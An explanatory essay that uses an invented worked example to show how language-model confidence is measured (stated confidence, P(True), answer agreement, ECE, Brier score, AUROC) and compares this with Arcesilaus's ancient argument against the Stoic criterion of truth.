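# Whether an AI system's stated confidence can be a criterion of truth: Arcesilaus's argument and the calibration evidence

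## The criterion of truth and the measurement of a model's confidence

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can attach a degree of confidence to their answers. Suppose a user asks in what year a minor composer died, and the model gives a year with a stated confidence of 95%. The user knows from experience that the model gets about 60% of such questions right. If the answers marked "95%" are also right 60% of the time, the stated confidence is uninformative. If they are right 80% of the time, it is informative but too high. If they were always right, the user could stop checking them.

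Philosophers in Athens debated a similar question in the third century BCE. They asked whether anything about how a belief seems to the person holding it, such as its clarity or the conviction that comes with it, can show that the belief is true. Arcesilaus, who led the Academy Plato had founded, attacked the most ambitious positive answer of the time. Older reference works also credit him with the more direct argument that strength of conviction cannot validate a belief, because people hold contradictory beliefs with equal conviction.

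### Impression, assent and the criterion

A criterion of truth, in this debate, is a means of telling true beliefs from false ones. The idea came from Epicurus, who also called it a *kanôn*, literally a measuring stick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Skepticism* (2010) explains that Epicurus tested claims about hidden things, such as atoms, against what the senses make evident. Arcesilaus attacked a different criterion, that of Zeno, the founder of Stoicism, who was twenty or thirty years older than Arcesilaus and had studied at the Academy.

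Zeno distinguished impressions from assent. An impression is how something appears to a mind before the mind accepts or rejects it. A straight stick half under water gives the impression of a bent stick, even to someone who knows it is straight. Assent is accepting an impression as true, which is how the Stoics defined forming a belief. A mind can also reject an impression, or it can suspend judgement (*epochê* in Greek) by withholding assent from both a claim and its denial. For example, someone who suspends judgement on whether the number of stars is even accepts neither that it is even nor that it is odd.

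Cicero says that Zeno taught the scheme with his hands, in a passage that CAMWS, an association of classicists, gives in English. An open hand with the fingers spread stood for the impression, and fingers drawn in a little stood for assent. A closed fist stood for the firm grasp that Zeno named *katalêpsis*. A fist gripped tightly by the other hand stood for knowledge, which Zeno said only the wise have.

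Zeno advised people to assent only to the impressions he called cognitive. A person who managed this would never believe anything false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arcesilaus* (2005) breaks his definition of a cognitive impression into three conditions. The impression is true; its object caused it, in a way that makes it represent the object correctly; and it is of a kind that could not be false. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such impressions self-certifying, since they need no outside confirmation. The sight of one's own hand in good light might qualify. The sight of a friend far off across a square probably would not, even if it really is the friend. Arcesilaus granted that many impressions are true and have the right causes, but he denied that any is of a kind that could not be false. He concluded that, on the Stoics' own principles, one should suspend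 judgement about everything.

This vocabulary also applies to language models, but the roles are divided differently. In Zeno's account, a single mind has the impression and assents to it, whereas a model supplies the answer and the confidence, and the user decides whether to assent. Whether the stated confidence expresses anything like conviction is disputed, but either way the user has to decide whether to rely on it as a criterion of truth.

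Two questions about confidence as a criterion of truth recur in both the ancient and modern debate. The first is whether high confidence ever accompanies a false answer. The Stoic Zeno's criterion had to be infallible, so a single false belief that met it would refute it. The second is whether answers given with more confidence are right more often. If they are, confidence can be useful without being infallible, just as a barometer is worth consulting even though it is regularly wrong.

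### Three ways of obtaining a model's confidence

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, then selects one at random, weighted by those probabilities. Researchers have found three main ways to derive a degree of confidence in a claim from this process. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, illustrate them with the claim that David Fincher directed the film *Fight Club*.

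The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask the model. A researcher asks how confident it is that Fincher directed the film, the model outputs "75%", and the researcher records 0.75. This is stated confidence, which many papers call verbalised confidence. The method goes back to *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (2022), in which Lin, Hilton and Evans trained GPT-3 to add such a number or word to its answers, and to *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), in which Tian, Mitchell and colleagues obtained the numbers from chat models by prompting alone.

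Stated confidence is convenient to measure because it requires only text from the model. The request for it can come with the question or after the model has answered. It can call for a number or for a phrase such as "almost certain", which must then be converted to a probability. Tian and colleagues did this in two ways. One used a survey in which 123 people said what probability they attach to each phrase, and the other used how often answers bearing the phrase had proved correct on a separate set of questions. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a multiple-choice test and requests a letter from A to D and a number from 0 to 100, where 25 marks a pure guess.

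The method known as P(True) uses the probabilities underneath the text. The researcher shows the model a question with a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and reads off the probability of "True" as the next token. The usual formula discards all other continuations:

P(True) = p("True") / [p("True") + p("False")]

The name comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). Lin and colleagues used nearly the same quantity that year under another name. The probability of the answer itself can be misleadingly low because one answer has many wordings. "Washington", "George Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" split the probability among them, so each can score low even when there is no competing answer. The true-or-false format avoids this by using the probability of a single token, whichever wording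 the answer has.

Many commercial models do not expose token probabilities, so researchers use substitutes. Tian and colleagues asked the true-or-false question repeatedly and counted the replies. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, had the model report the probability in a second call. They kept the label P(True), although this is really a stated confidence. P(True) can therefore refer to different measurements in different papers.

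Agreement among repeated answers does without any report. The researcher asks the same question k times, with the lottery left on, and takes the share of answers that match the one under examination:

agreement = (number of matching answers) / k

If 95 of 100 replies name Fincher, the confidence is 0.95. If 40 name Fincher, 35 Sofia Coppola and 25 Quentin Tarantino, it is 0.40. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), an early source, proposed sampling several lines of reasoning mainly to improve accuracy, and noted that the spread of answers also gives an estimate of uncertainty. A person, or more often another program, has to decide which answers match. The number of samples limits how fine the measure can be. With three samples, agreement can only be 0, ⅓, ⅔ or 1.

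The samples vary because the model draws each reply at random according to its probabilities. Treating that variation as uncertainty about the world assumes that the model's probabilities of producing the various answers match its confidence in them. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) make this assumption explicit in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*. It is questionable because users can adjust the randomness through a setting called temperature. At a temperature of zero, the replies will nearly always be the same, however little the model knows about film directors.

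Stated confidence, P(True) and agreement can differ on the same questions. Meyer and colleagues compared all three and concluded that they are not interchangeable. The quality measures that follow apply equally to each, because they use only a number between 0 and 1 for each answer and a judgment of whether the answer was correct.

### Measuring confidence on ten answers

Suppose a user asks a model ten questions, records the confidence it states with each answer, and then checks whether each answer is correct. The figures here are invented. The last column shows the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome. The outcome is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is incorrect.

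| Answer | Stated confidence | Correct? | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | yes | 0.0025 |
| 2 | 0.95 | yes | 0.0025 |
| 3 | 0.95 | yes | 0.0025 |
| 4 | 0.95 | yes | 0.0025 |
| 5 | 0.95 | no | 0.9025 |
| 6 | 0.70 | yes | 0.0900 |
| 7 | 0.70 | yes | 0.0900 |
| 8 | 0.70 | no | 0.4900 |
| 9 | 0.70 | no | 0.4900 |
| 10 | 0.50 | no | 0.2500 |

Six of the ten answers are correct. Calibration is agreement between confidence and frequency of truth. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every value p that it states,

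Pr(correct | stated confidence = p) = p

Of the five answers this model gave at 95% confidence, four (80%) are correct. Of the four at 70%, two (50%) are correct, and the one answer at 50% is wrong. The model appears overconfident at every level, but ten answers are very weak evidence. A model perfectly calibrated at 95% would still get at least one of five such answers wrong about 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵).

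Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses these gaps into one figure. One sorts the answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence, takes the distance between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the distances with weights for the size of the bin:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / n) × |confidenceₖ − accuracyₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of answers in bin k and n is the total. With one bin for each level of confidence, the calibration error for the table is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.205. A perfectly calibrated model would score 0. The result can change with the choice of bins, and papers calculate it differently. Kadavath and colleagues put an equal number of predictions in each of ten bins, while ffrench-Constant and colleagues use ten bins of equal width. Tian and colleagues square the gaps. Matta and colleagues also square them, over twenty bins, and take the square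 root of the average. These differences alone often make calibration errors from different papers impossible to compare.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average of the last column:

Brier = (1/n) × Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the confidence in answer i and yᵢ is 1 or 0. The column adds up to 2.3225, so the score is 0.232, and lower is better. Nearly two fifths of the total comes from answer 5, the one mistake at 95%.

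Squaring the error also means that a model gets its best expected score only by stating the true probability that its answer is correct, which is not the case with ECE. If that probability is q and the model's stated confidence is p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is zero only when p = q. The second does not depend on p, so a perfectly calibrated model can still have a Brier score well above zero, as Lin and colleagues point out.

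An identity from weather forecasting, which Murphy published in 1973, takes the score apart, and Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, apply it to language models:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Despite its name, reliability measures error. It is the weighted average of the squared calibration gaps, here 0.05225. Resolution is the weighted average squared distance between each bin's accuracy and the overall accuracy of 60%, here 0.06. It is higher when the bins better separate right answers from wrong ones. Uncertainty depends only on the overall accuracy and equals 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty is 0.05225 − 0.06 + 0.24 = 0.23225, as before.

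Discrimination, meaning how well confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, has a measure of its own, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of correct answers that clear a threshold against the share of incorrect answers that clear it, as the threshold moves from high to low. The area beneath it has a simpler reading. Draw one correct and one incorrect answer at random; the AUROC is the probability that the correct one carries the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half:

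AUROC = (pairs ranked rightly + ½ × tied pairs) / (all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer)

Six correct and four incorrect answers make 24 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 14 pairs, the two are tied in 8, and in the other 2 a correct answer at 70% ranks below the incorrect answer at 95%. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (14 + 4) / 24 = 0.75, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence figures. If the model had halved every figure in the table, the AUROC would still be 0.75, even though the answers at 47.5% would be correct 80% of the time.

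### The constant predictor

A rule that replaced the model's confidence with 60% on every question would put all ten answers in one bin. The average confidence and the accuracy in that bin are both 0.6, so the calibration error is zero. Matta and colleagues show more generally that a predictor that always outputs a model's overall accuracy, whatever that accuracy is, is perfectly calibrated on the questions concerned. Tian and colleagues note the special case of a system that guesses at random on two-way questions and reports 50% each time. Neither system gives a user any reason to trust one answer more than another, since every pair of answers is tied and the AUROC is 0.5.

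Two more rules make the comparison clearer. The first keeps the model's groups but replaces each group's stated confidence with its observed accuracy, so 95% becomes 80%, 70% becomes 50%, and 50% becomes 0%. The second assigns 100% to every correct answer and 0% to every incorrect one.

| Confidence rule | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's stated confidence | 0.205 | 0.232 | 0.75 |
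| Always 60% | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |
| Each group relabelled with its accuracy | 0 | 0.180 | 0.75 |
| 100% if correct, 0% if incorrect | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Three of the four rules are perfectly calibrated, yet they range from useless to flawless. The Brier score separates them, but the constant predictor scores only 0.008 worse than the model, because the model's overconfidence offsets most of what it gains by sorting right answers from wrong ones. The difference is much larger for someone who has time to check only half of the answers. Checking the five answers in which the model is least confident catches three of the four mistakes. The constant predictor gives every answer the same confidence, so the five checks would have to be chosen at random and would catch two mistakes on average. Relabelling also shows that poor calibration is easier to fix than poor sorting, since changing the labels removed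 it, though this required the answer key.

Even the perfect calibration of "always 60%" holds only for the ten questions as a whole. If the first five concern geography and the last five chemistry, the model gets 80% of the geography right and 40% of the chemistry. The constant 60% is then 20 points too low for geography and 20 points too high for chemistry, so it misleads a user who asks only about chemistry. Matta and colleagues make the general point that calibration is a property of a confidence measure on a particular set of questions, and that good calibration on the whole set doesn't guarantee good calibration on its parts.

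Real models can come close to the constant predictor. Ghosh and colleagues found that, after recalibration, the stated confidence of small Qwen2.5 models clustered near their overall accuracy. It therefore looked well calibrated but distinguished poorly between correct and incorrect answers.

The rule in the table's last row comes nearest to what Zeno wanted, but it would still not satisfy the definition of a cognitive impression. A perfect score shows only that no false answer received high confidence among the questions checked. Zeno required an impression of a kind that could not be false, and no finite list of successes can establish that. Failure is much easier to show, since answer 5 in the invented table is enough to rule out 95% confidence as a criterion in the Stoic sense. An answer at that level is still twice as likely to be correct as one below it.

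## Arcesilaus and the Stoics on whether conviction can certify itself

The argument about strength of conviction comes from a modern source, the 1911 *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, which reports Arcesilaus as holding that "strength of intellectual conviction cannot be regarded as valid", because it is "characteristic equally of contradictory convictions". Arcesilaus wrote nothing, and the sentence is the encyclopaedia's own paraphrase. The entry lists passages in Cicero, Diogenes Laertius and Sextus Empiricus as evidence for his doctrines, but none of them contains this argument. They report instead that Arcesilaus matched every argument with a counter-argument of equal weight, and that he held that any true impression could have a false one just like it. The paraphrase seems to combine the two, taking the contradictory claims from the opposed arguments and the idea of a state of mind that accompanies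 truth and falsehood alike from the argument about impressions.

Both arguments survive only at second or third hand. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Arcesilaus's pupil Pythodorus wrote some of his arguments down, and the Stoic Chrysippus preserved others while answering them. Later Academics reworked them, above all Carneades, who led the school a century afterwards. The fullest surviving account is the *Academica* (*Academic Questions* in an older translation), a dialogue that the Roman statesman Cicero wrote about two hundred years after Arcesilaus died. In it the general Lucullus defends the Stoic theory of knowledge as he heard it from Antiochus, an Academic who had come to side with the Stoics, and Cicero replies for the sceptical Academy. Sextus wrote in the second or third century CE and belonged to a rival sceptical school, the Pyrrhonists. *The main primary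 Sources for Academic and Pyrrhonian Skepticism* prints his report in translation beside the relevant pages of Cicero.

The Britannica entry probably mixes these layers. According to the entry, Arcesilaus advised people to be content with probability as a practical guide, but Sextus says that he ranked nothing as more convincing than anything else. There is better evidence that Carneades treated probability as a guide.

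### Arguments of equal weight

Arcesilaus taught by refutation. He told his listeners to state an opinion rather than ask him questions, then attacked it while they defended it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Greek Skepticism* quotes Cicero's description of these sessions, which Cicero regarded as a revival of Socrates's practice. Cicero explains that their purpose was to show people arguments of equal weight on opposite sides of a question, which made it easier to withhold assent from both. Diogenes Laertius, an ancient biographer of the philosophers, wrongly calls Arcesilaus the first person to argue both sides of a question. The Sophists had done it long before.

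Suppose a listener argues that pleasure is the highest good. Arcesilaus argues that it is not, and the listener finds the two arguments equally strong. He then has no better reason to accept the claim than to deny it, so he suspends judgement, however sure he feels. He might still feel sure about pleasure, as a gambler can feel sure of red while knowing the odds, because a person's conviction need not follow the arguments.

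The method also deals with one question at a time. To reach a general conclusion, Arcesilaus would need an equally good counter-argument to every claim, and winning many debates can't establish that such a counter-argument always exists. The Pyrrhonists did adopt the general version as their chief principle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Sextus Empiricus* words as "to every account an equal account is opposed".

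A passage in Plato's *Theaetetus* (158b–d) is closer to the Britannica's wording than either of the arguments attributed to Arcesilaus. Socrates asks how anyone could prove that he is awake and not dreaming the present conversation. People spend about half their lives asleep, he says, and in each state they are equally convinced that what appears to them is real. The same is true of illness and madness, though these take up less time, and it would be absurd to decide what is true by how long each state lasts. In these cases one person holds conflicting beliefs with equal conviction, though at different times. Arcesilaus owned and admired Plato's books, so he may well have known the passage, which makes it a plausible antecedent but not a documented source.

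### False impressions just like true ones

Cicero presents Arcesilaus's best-known argument, which concerns impressions, as a conversation with Zeno, though he signals that he is imagining it. Arcesilaus asked what would happen if a wise person could grasp nothing and yet ought never to hold a mere opinion. Zeno answered that there was something to grasp, namely an impression that comes from a real object and reproduces it exactly. Arcesilaus then asked what would follow if a true impression were just like a false one. Zeno conceded that nobody could grasp anything by means of such an impression, so he added a third condition to his definition, that a cognitive impression is of a kind that could not be false. Arcesilaus accepted the addition and set out to show that no impression meets it.

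The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the argument in five steps, which in slightly simpler words are these:

1. Some impressions are true.
2. No false impression is cognitive.
3. If a true impression is indistinguishable from a possible false one, it is not cognitive.
4. Every true impression is indistinguishable from a possible false one.
5. Therefore no impression is cognitive.

The conclusion follows because step 2 rules out the false impressions, and steps 3 and 4 together rule out the true ones. Step 1 is not needed for the deduction, but it makes clear that the argument is compatible with there being truths. The Stoics accepted the first three steps, since steps 2 and 3 only spell out Zeno's definition. As Cicero says, the whole contest was about step 4.

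Arcesilaus's own argument for step 4 is lost, but later Academics argued for it with two kinds of example, and he probably did too. One kind involves objects that look alike. Publius Servilius Geminus had a twin, Quintus. Someone who sees Publius and takes him for Quintus has a false impression, and nothing in it distinguishes it from a true impression of Quintus. Cicero then asks how this observer can be certain that he is seeing Gaius Cotta when he seems to be. Eggs were the proverbial example of things that look alike. Manufactured things may be even harder to tell apart. The sculptor Lysippus could have cast a hundred statues of Alexander from the same bronze, and one ring can leave a hundred identical marks in wax.

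Other examples involve abnormal states of mind. The poet Ennius dreamed that Homer stood before him. When he woke, he said only that Homer had seemed to be there, but Cicero argues that while he slept he was as sure of it as he would have been awake. Hercules, in a fit of madness, shot his own sons, thinking they were his enemy's. Thorsrud, in *Arcesilaus and Carneades*, points out that people do not act this way without great confidence. Cicero concludes that true and false impressions do not differ "as far as the assent of the mind is concerned". Of the arguments in the *Academica*, this one is closest to the Britannica's sentence. It shows that a false belief can carry full conviction, but it does not show that the contradictory of every belief does.

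The Academics also argued from the Stoic belief that gods send some dreams and omens. If a god can make a false impression convincing, they asked, why not one that is very like the truth, then one that people can barely tell from the truth, then one that they can't tell from it, and finally one that doesn't differ from it at all? Lucullus objects to this way of arguing by small steps. He says nobody has to grant that gods can do everything or would do such a thing, and that the same method could take us from the likeness of wolves and dogs to the conclusion that they are the same animal. The objection is fair, and the argument shows at most that the Stoics had no obvious point at which to stop agreeing.

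Step 4 covers every true impression, and Thorsrud explains how the Academics could generalise to it from the special cases of twins and dreams. Suppose someone sees a close friend in good light, and the friend has no twin. A stranger with the same face could still have been standing there instead, and the impression would have been the same. Any impression could have had a different cause from the one it appears to have. On this reading, the examples only illustrate this possibility, and the argument doesn't require that any two people have ever looked exactly alike.

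### From "nothing is cognitive" to suspending judgement

Arcesilaus needed a second Stoic doctrine, that a wise person never holds opinions, to get from the claim that no impression is cognitive to the conclusion that people should stop forming beliefs. The Stoics used "opinion" for assent to an impression that is not cognitive, even if the impression is true. So if no impression is cognitive, every assent is an opinion, and a wise person will never assent to anything. Sextus gives the argument in this form and adds that withholding assent is the same as suspending judgement.

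That last step requires more than a lack of assent. Someone who has never wondered whether the number of the stars is even has neither assented to the claim nor suspended judgement about it. Suspending judgement, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, presupposes that a person has examined the reasons and found them balanced. Sextus's version therefore also needs the opposed arguments, or at least some examination of the question.

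The ban on opinion matters more. According to Cicero, Arcesilaus agreed with Zeno about it and thought nothing was more shameful than assenting to something before knowing it. Someone who rejects the ban can accept the rest of the argument and conclude, as Carneades sometimes did, that the wise person will sometimes assent and therefore sometimes hold opinions. Applied to a language model, the ban would forbid a user to believe any answer that could be false, even one with a 99% chance of being right.

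Zeno placed the grasp (*katalêpsis*) between opinion and knowledge, and Sextus reports a further objection to this. The objection is that a grasp occurs either in a wise person, in whom it is knowledge, or in a fool, in whom it is opinion, so the word "grasp" names no third thing. This objection seems weaker, because Zeno could reply that the wise and the foolish grasp the same thing, but only the wise hold on to it firmly enough to resist every argument.

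### The Stoic defence and the Academic answers

The Stoics' first line of defence was that no two things are exactly alike, not even two hairs or two grains of sand. If two objects differ, a sufficiently accurate impression of one must differ from an impression of the other. An expert may see differences that a novice misses. Cicero has Lucullus say that poultry keepers on the island of Delos could look at an egg and tell which hen had laid it. Mothers distinguish twins whom strangers confuse, painters see things in shadows that other people do not, and musicians recognise a piece from the flute-player's first note. Even without special training, people improve their impressions by changing the light or moving closer. Lucullus claims only that the senses are trustworthy when they are healthy and nothing hinders them.

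Lucullus adds that a wise person who cannot yet tell two similar things apart will withhold assent until practice makes the difference plain. This is a good reply to the examples because it explains the mistake people make with twins as careless assent to an impression that was never cognitive. On this account, such mistakes justify caution about twins but not suspending judgement about everything.

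The Academics answered that a difference nobody notices is no help. Cicero is willing to grant that no two people are exactly alike, since his argument requires only that they can seem so. He replies to the appeal to experts that if seeing and hearing properly takes such rare skill, most people can't see or hear. Thorsrud concludes that the Stoics show it to be logically possible to train one's senses until only cognitive impressions seem convincing. In practice, two impressions may be too alike for any human being to tell apart. Selective caution has the same weakness. The man who takes Publius for Quintus may not know that Quintus has a twin, so nothing warns him to be cautious. To withhold assent at the right moments, he would already have to know which of his impressions he could trust.

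Antiochus denied that dreams and madness carry as much conviction as normal perception. Drunk people hesitate and give only feeble assent to what they see, people going mad often sense at first that something is unreal, and sleepers dismiss their dreams as soon as they wake. Cicero replied that what people think afterwards is irrelevant, because the question is how things seemed at the time. Antiochus also needs every false impression to be feebler than every cognitive one. The Academics can therefore concede that most dreams are hazy, since a single vivid one would refute him.

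The Stoics also held that a wise man in a frenzy suspends all assent because he can't see any difference between his impressions. The Academics took this as an admission that a person sometimes can't tell his own impressions apart. Lucullus thought the example supported his own side, since a person who could never see a difference would suspend judgement always or never, and the wise man does so only sometimes. Both points hold, because some impressions differ noticeably from others, but not always when a person needs to distinguish them.

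Later Stoics added that a cognitive impression is the criterion of truth only when there is no obstacle. Sextus explains their reason with the myth of Alcestis (*Against the Logicians* 7.253–257). After she died, Heracles brought her back from the underworld to her husband, Admetus. Admetus saw her clearly, and his impression met all of Zeno's conditions, but he did not believe it because he reasoned that the dead do not return. Without such an obstacle, these Stoics said, a cognitive impression all but drags a person to assent.

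The clause separates a good impression from the conviction that usually comes with it, which Admetus's case seems to require. It also makes the criterion less self-sufficient. Another of Admetus's beliefs, a sensible one that failed in this case, led him to reject a truth. The absence of an obstacle guarantees nothing either, since Ennius felt none while he dreamed of Homer. Applying the clause also requires a further test to establish that no obstacle is present, which invites a regress. The Academics told the same story for their own purposes. In the version Sextus Empiricus attributes to them in *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, Admetus's impression is convincing and he has examined it, but what he takes himself to know still overrides it.

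The most promising defence identifies cognitive impressions by their causal origin, not by felt conviction. On Zeno's definition, the object causes the impression and shapes it exactly. On a purely causal reading, the sight of one's hand is cognitive because the hand produced it in the right way, whereas a dream of the hand is not, even if the two feel the same. The third condition is then easy to satisfy, because a false impression would have had a different causal history. Dreams and twins are therefore no longer counterexamples to the definition.

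Thorsrud doubts that this can be the whole of the Stoic view. If Zeno meant only causal origin while Arcesilaus was asking for a mark that people can notice, the two had no real disagreement, and it would be strange that neither school noticed in over a century of argument. Philo of Larissa, a later head of the Academy, did reach something like a compromise, in which people have many true and properly caused impressions but cannot say for certain which they are. Zeno needed more than that, because his wise person assents only to cognitive impressions and so has to be able to tell them from the rest. The Stoics tried to explain this ability by saying that an expert's impression forms in a craftsmanlike way that leaves the expert aware of the features that make the object unique. But once the Stoics required awareness, the Academics could ask again whether the same awareness might accompany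 a mistake.

The causal reading applies to language models. A model may produce one correct date because its training data recorded the date many times, and another by a lucky guess. The first answer has a much better origin, but a user who sees only "95%" beside each answer cannot tell from that figure which is which.

### The weak premise and the strong premise

The weak premise that some false beliefs are held with as much conviction as true ones is easy to confuse with the strong premise that conviction is always as strong for a claim as for its negation. Ennius's dream and Hercules's madness support the weak premise, but the Britannica's paraphrase, in which conviction is "characteristic equally of contradictory convictions", reads more like the strong one.

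Bayes' rule shows how far apart they are. It gives the chance that an answer is correct once one knows that it came with high confidence:

P(correct | high) = P(high | correct) × P(correct) / [P(high | correct) × P(correct) + P(high | incorrect) × P(incorrect)]

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 600 right. It states high confidence for 90% of the correct answers, which makes 540, and for 45% of the incorrect ones, which makes 180. Of the 720 answers with high confidence, 540 are correct:

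(0.90 × 0.60) / (0.90 × 0.60 + 0.45 × 0.40) = 0.54 / 0.72 = 75%

Answers given with high confidence are correct 75% of the time, compared with 60% for all answers. Low confidence is also informative, since only 60 of the other 280 answers (about 21%) are correct. Yet the weak premise is true of this model, because it gave 180 false answers with the same high confidence as its true ones.

If the model had also been highly confident in 90% of its incorrect answers, the calculation would be 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.36) = 60%, and the user would have learned nothing from the stated confidence. Any rate that is the same for correct and incorrect answers cancels out of the formula. The table keeps the 90% for correct answers and varies the rate for incorrect ones.

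| Incorrect answers given with high confidence | Chance that a high-confidence answer is correct |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 99.3% |
| 45% | 75% |
| 90% | 60% |

Only the first row could satisfy Zeno. The weak premise rules out that row but leaves the others open, including the one in which high-confidence answers are right 99.3% of the time, so it defeats only an infallible criterion.

The strong premise would put the model in the last row. Exactly one of any claim and its contradictory is true. If conviction is always equal for both, it is high for truths exactly as often as for falsehoods, and so can't be used to tell them apart. The sceptic doesn't need a premise this strong, because conviction could vary from claim to claim and still be useless, as long as it was no more likely to be high for truths than for falsehoods.

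None of the ancient arguments establishes the strong premise. The appeal to opposed arguments would come closest if Arcesilaus could always find an equal counter-argument and people's convictions always followed the arguments, but the reports support neither condition. Step 4 of the indistinguishability argument requires only that each true impression could have a false counterpart, however rarely false counterparts occur. It can be mistaken for the strong premise because it applies to every true impression. If recognising a friend's face misled you once in a million meetings, that would be enough for step 4, but the recognition would still be excellent evidence that the friend was there.

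Cicero attributes to Epicurus the maxim that if one of a person's senses has ever judged wrongly, nobody should trust any sense again. Cicero combines this with the Stoic admission that the senses sometimes err, and concludes, without adding an argument of his own, that they give no knowledge. The calculation shows why the maxim is poor general advice. One error proves that a source is fallible, but how far to trust it depends on how often it errs.

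### The charge of self-refutation

Opponents objected that the Academics could not state their position without contradicting it. The Stoic Antipater said that someone who claims that nothing can be grasped must admit that this claim, at least, can be grasped. Carneades replied that the claim covers everything, including itself. Arcesilaus had already avoided this objection, if Cicero is right that he denied knowing even the one thing Socrates claimed to know, that he knew nothing. Antiochus argued instead that the claim that nothing can be grasped was the foundation of the Academy's philosophy, and that a school must know that its foundation is sound. Cicero answered that the Academics hold this view, like all their others, as probable. That answer works for someone who accepts probability as a guide, but it is unclear whether Arcesilaus could give it, because on Sextus's account he found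 nothing more convincing than anything else.

Antiochus also claimed that the premises of the argument contradict each other. The Academics said that some impressions are false, and also that false impressions do not differ from true ones. Antiochus objected that they could not know some were false unless they had noticed a difference, and he used to say that no objection had troubled Philo more. Cicero replies that the Academics observe that some things are true and others false, but find no mark that would let them be certain which.

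Contradictory convictions make the reply stronger. Suppose one witness swears that a ship sailed on Monday and another swears that it did not. A judge can know that one of them is wrong without knowing which, because a claim and its denial cannot both be true. It is therefore consistent to say that a group of beliefs contains falsehoods and that nothing about the beliefs reveals which ones are false.

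Lucullus has another version of the charge. A proof leads from things people have grasped to something they had not, so a proof that nothing can be grasped implies that its own premises have not been grasped. The objection succeeds only if the Academics vouch for those premises. If they borrow them from the Stoics, the argument shows that Stoic beliefs lead to a conclusion the Stoics reject, so the Stoics must give up at least one of their beliefs.

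### What Arcesilaus himself believed

Scholars disagree about whether Arcesilaus accepted the conclusions he drew from Stoic premises. On the dialectical interpretation, which Couissin proposed in 1929, he showed the Stoics that by their own standards nobody knows anything and a wise person should suspend judgement about everything, but he held neither view himself. His method supports this reading, since like Socrates he argued from what other people said and avoided affirming anything. Sextus also carefully labels the premises as Stoic.

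Not every premise was Stoic, though. According to Blackson's *Academic Justifications of Assent*, the Stoics accepted that an impression with an indistinguishable false counterpart is not cognitive, and that without cognitive impressions one must withhold assent. But the Academics had to argue that every true impression has such a counterpart, which they did partly from things the Stoics granted, such as prophetic dreams and the wise man's frenzy. Blackson adds that a Socratic questioner can have beliefs. Arcesilaus could consistently have believed, for example, that the Stoics ought to accept his argument.

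The ancient testimony is a bigger problem for the dialectical interpretation. Cicero says that Arcesilaus thought it both true and honourable that a wise person should hold no opinions. Most of the other main sources also say he was committed to suspending judgement about everything. Some are late, and their authors had their own quarrels to pursue, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Chrysippus, a younger contemporary who had good reason to study him closely, understood him the same way.

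Cicero's *Academica* also gives two different accounts of Arcesilaus, according to Cooper's *Arcesilaus: Socratic and Skeptic* (2004). In one, Arcesilaus concludes from the limits of the senses, the weakness of the mind and the shortness of life that nothing can be known, and then that nobody should assent to anything. Cooper argues that this Arcesilaus had reached two conclusions, so he was not a sceptic in Sextus's sense, someone who goes on inquiring without reaching one. In the other account, Arcesilaus questions Zeno because he wants to discover the truth, and his view does not rest on those human limits.

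His advice on how to live raises the same problem. The Stoics objected that someone who never assents can never act. Arcesilaus answered that animals act on their impressions without assenting to them, and that a person who suspends judgement can choose whatever has a reasonable justification. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this answer the biggest obstacle to the dialectical interpretation, because a man who only wanted to refute the Stoics had no need to help them avoid the consequences of their own views. But "reasonable justification" comes from the Stoics' own definition of an appropriate action. He may have been showing them that, on their own principles, people can live well without the infallible knowledge they prized.

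If Arcesilaus did hold that one should suspend judgement about everything, he needed a way to hold it without assenting to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three proposals. The first is that he found himself unable to assent when the arguments on each side were balanced, so suspension happened to him and was not a rule he followed. This fits the reports about opposed arguments, but leaves it unclear why he would have bothered with a theory of reasonable action. The second is that he treated his views as working hypotheses, which a person can reason from without believing them. It is then hard to say how a life guided by hypotheses about everything would differ from an ordinary life guided by beliefs. The third is that years of seeing every position fail left him believing that nothing can be known, though he did not regard this belief as justified. Thorsrud similarly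 suggests that repeated success in refuting people led Arcesilaus to expect that knowledge is impossible, but did not make this the most reasonable view to defend.

The last proposal fits well with an argument against trusting conviction. On this proposal, Arcesilaus could feel strongly that nothing can be known and still decline to count the feeling as evidence. Critics reply that a belief its owner considers unsupported is hardly a belief, since believing something involves being answerable to reasons. That seems too strict, because people who are afraid of flying often expect a crash while knowing they have no good reason to.

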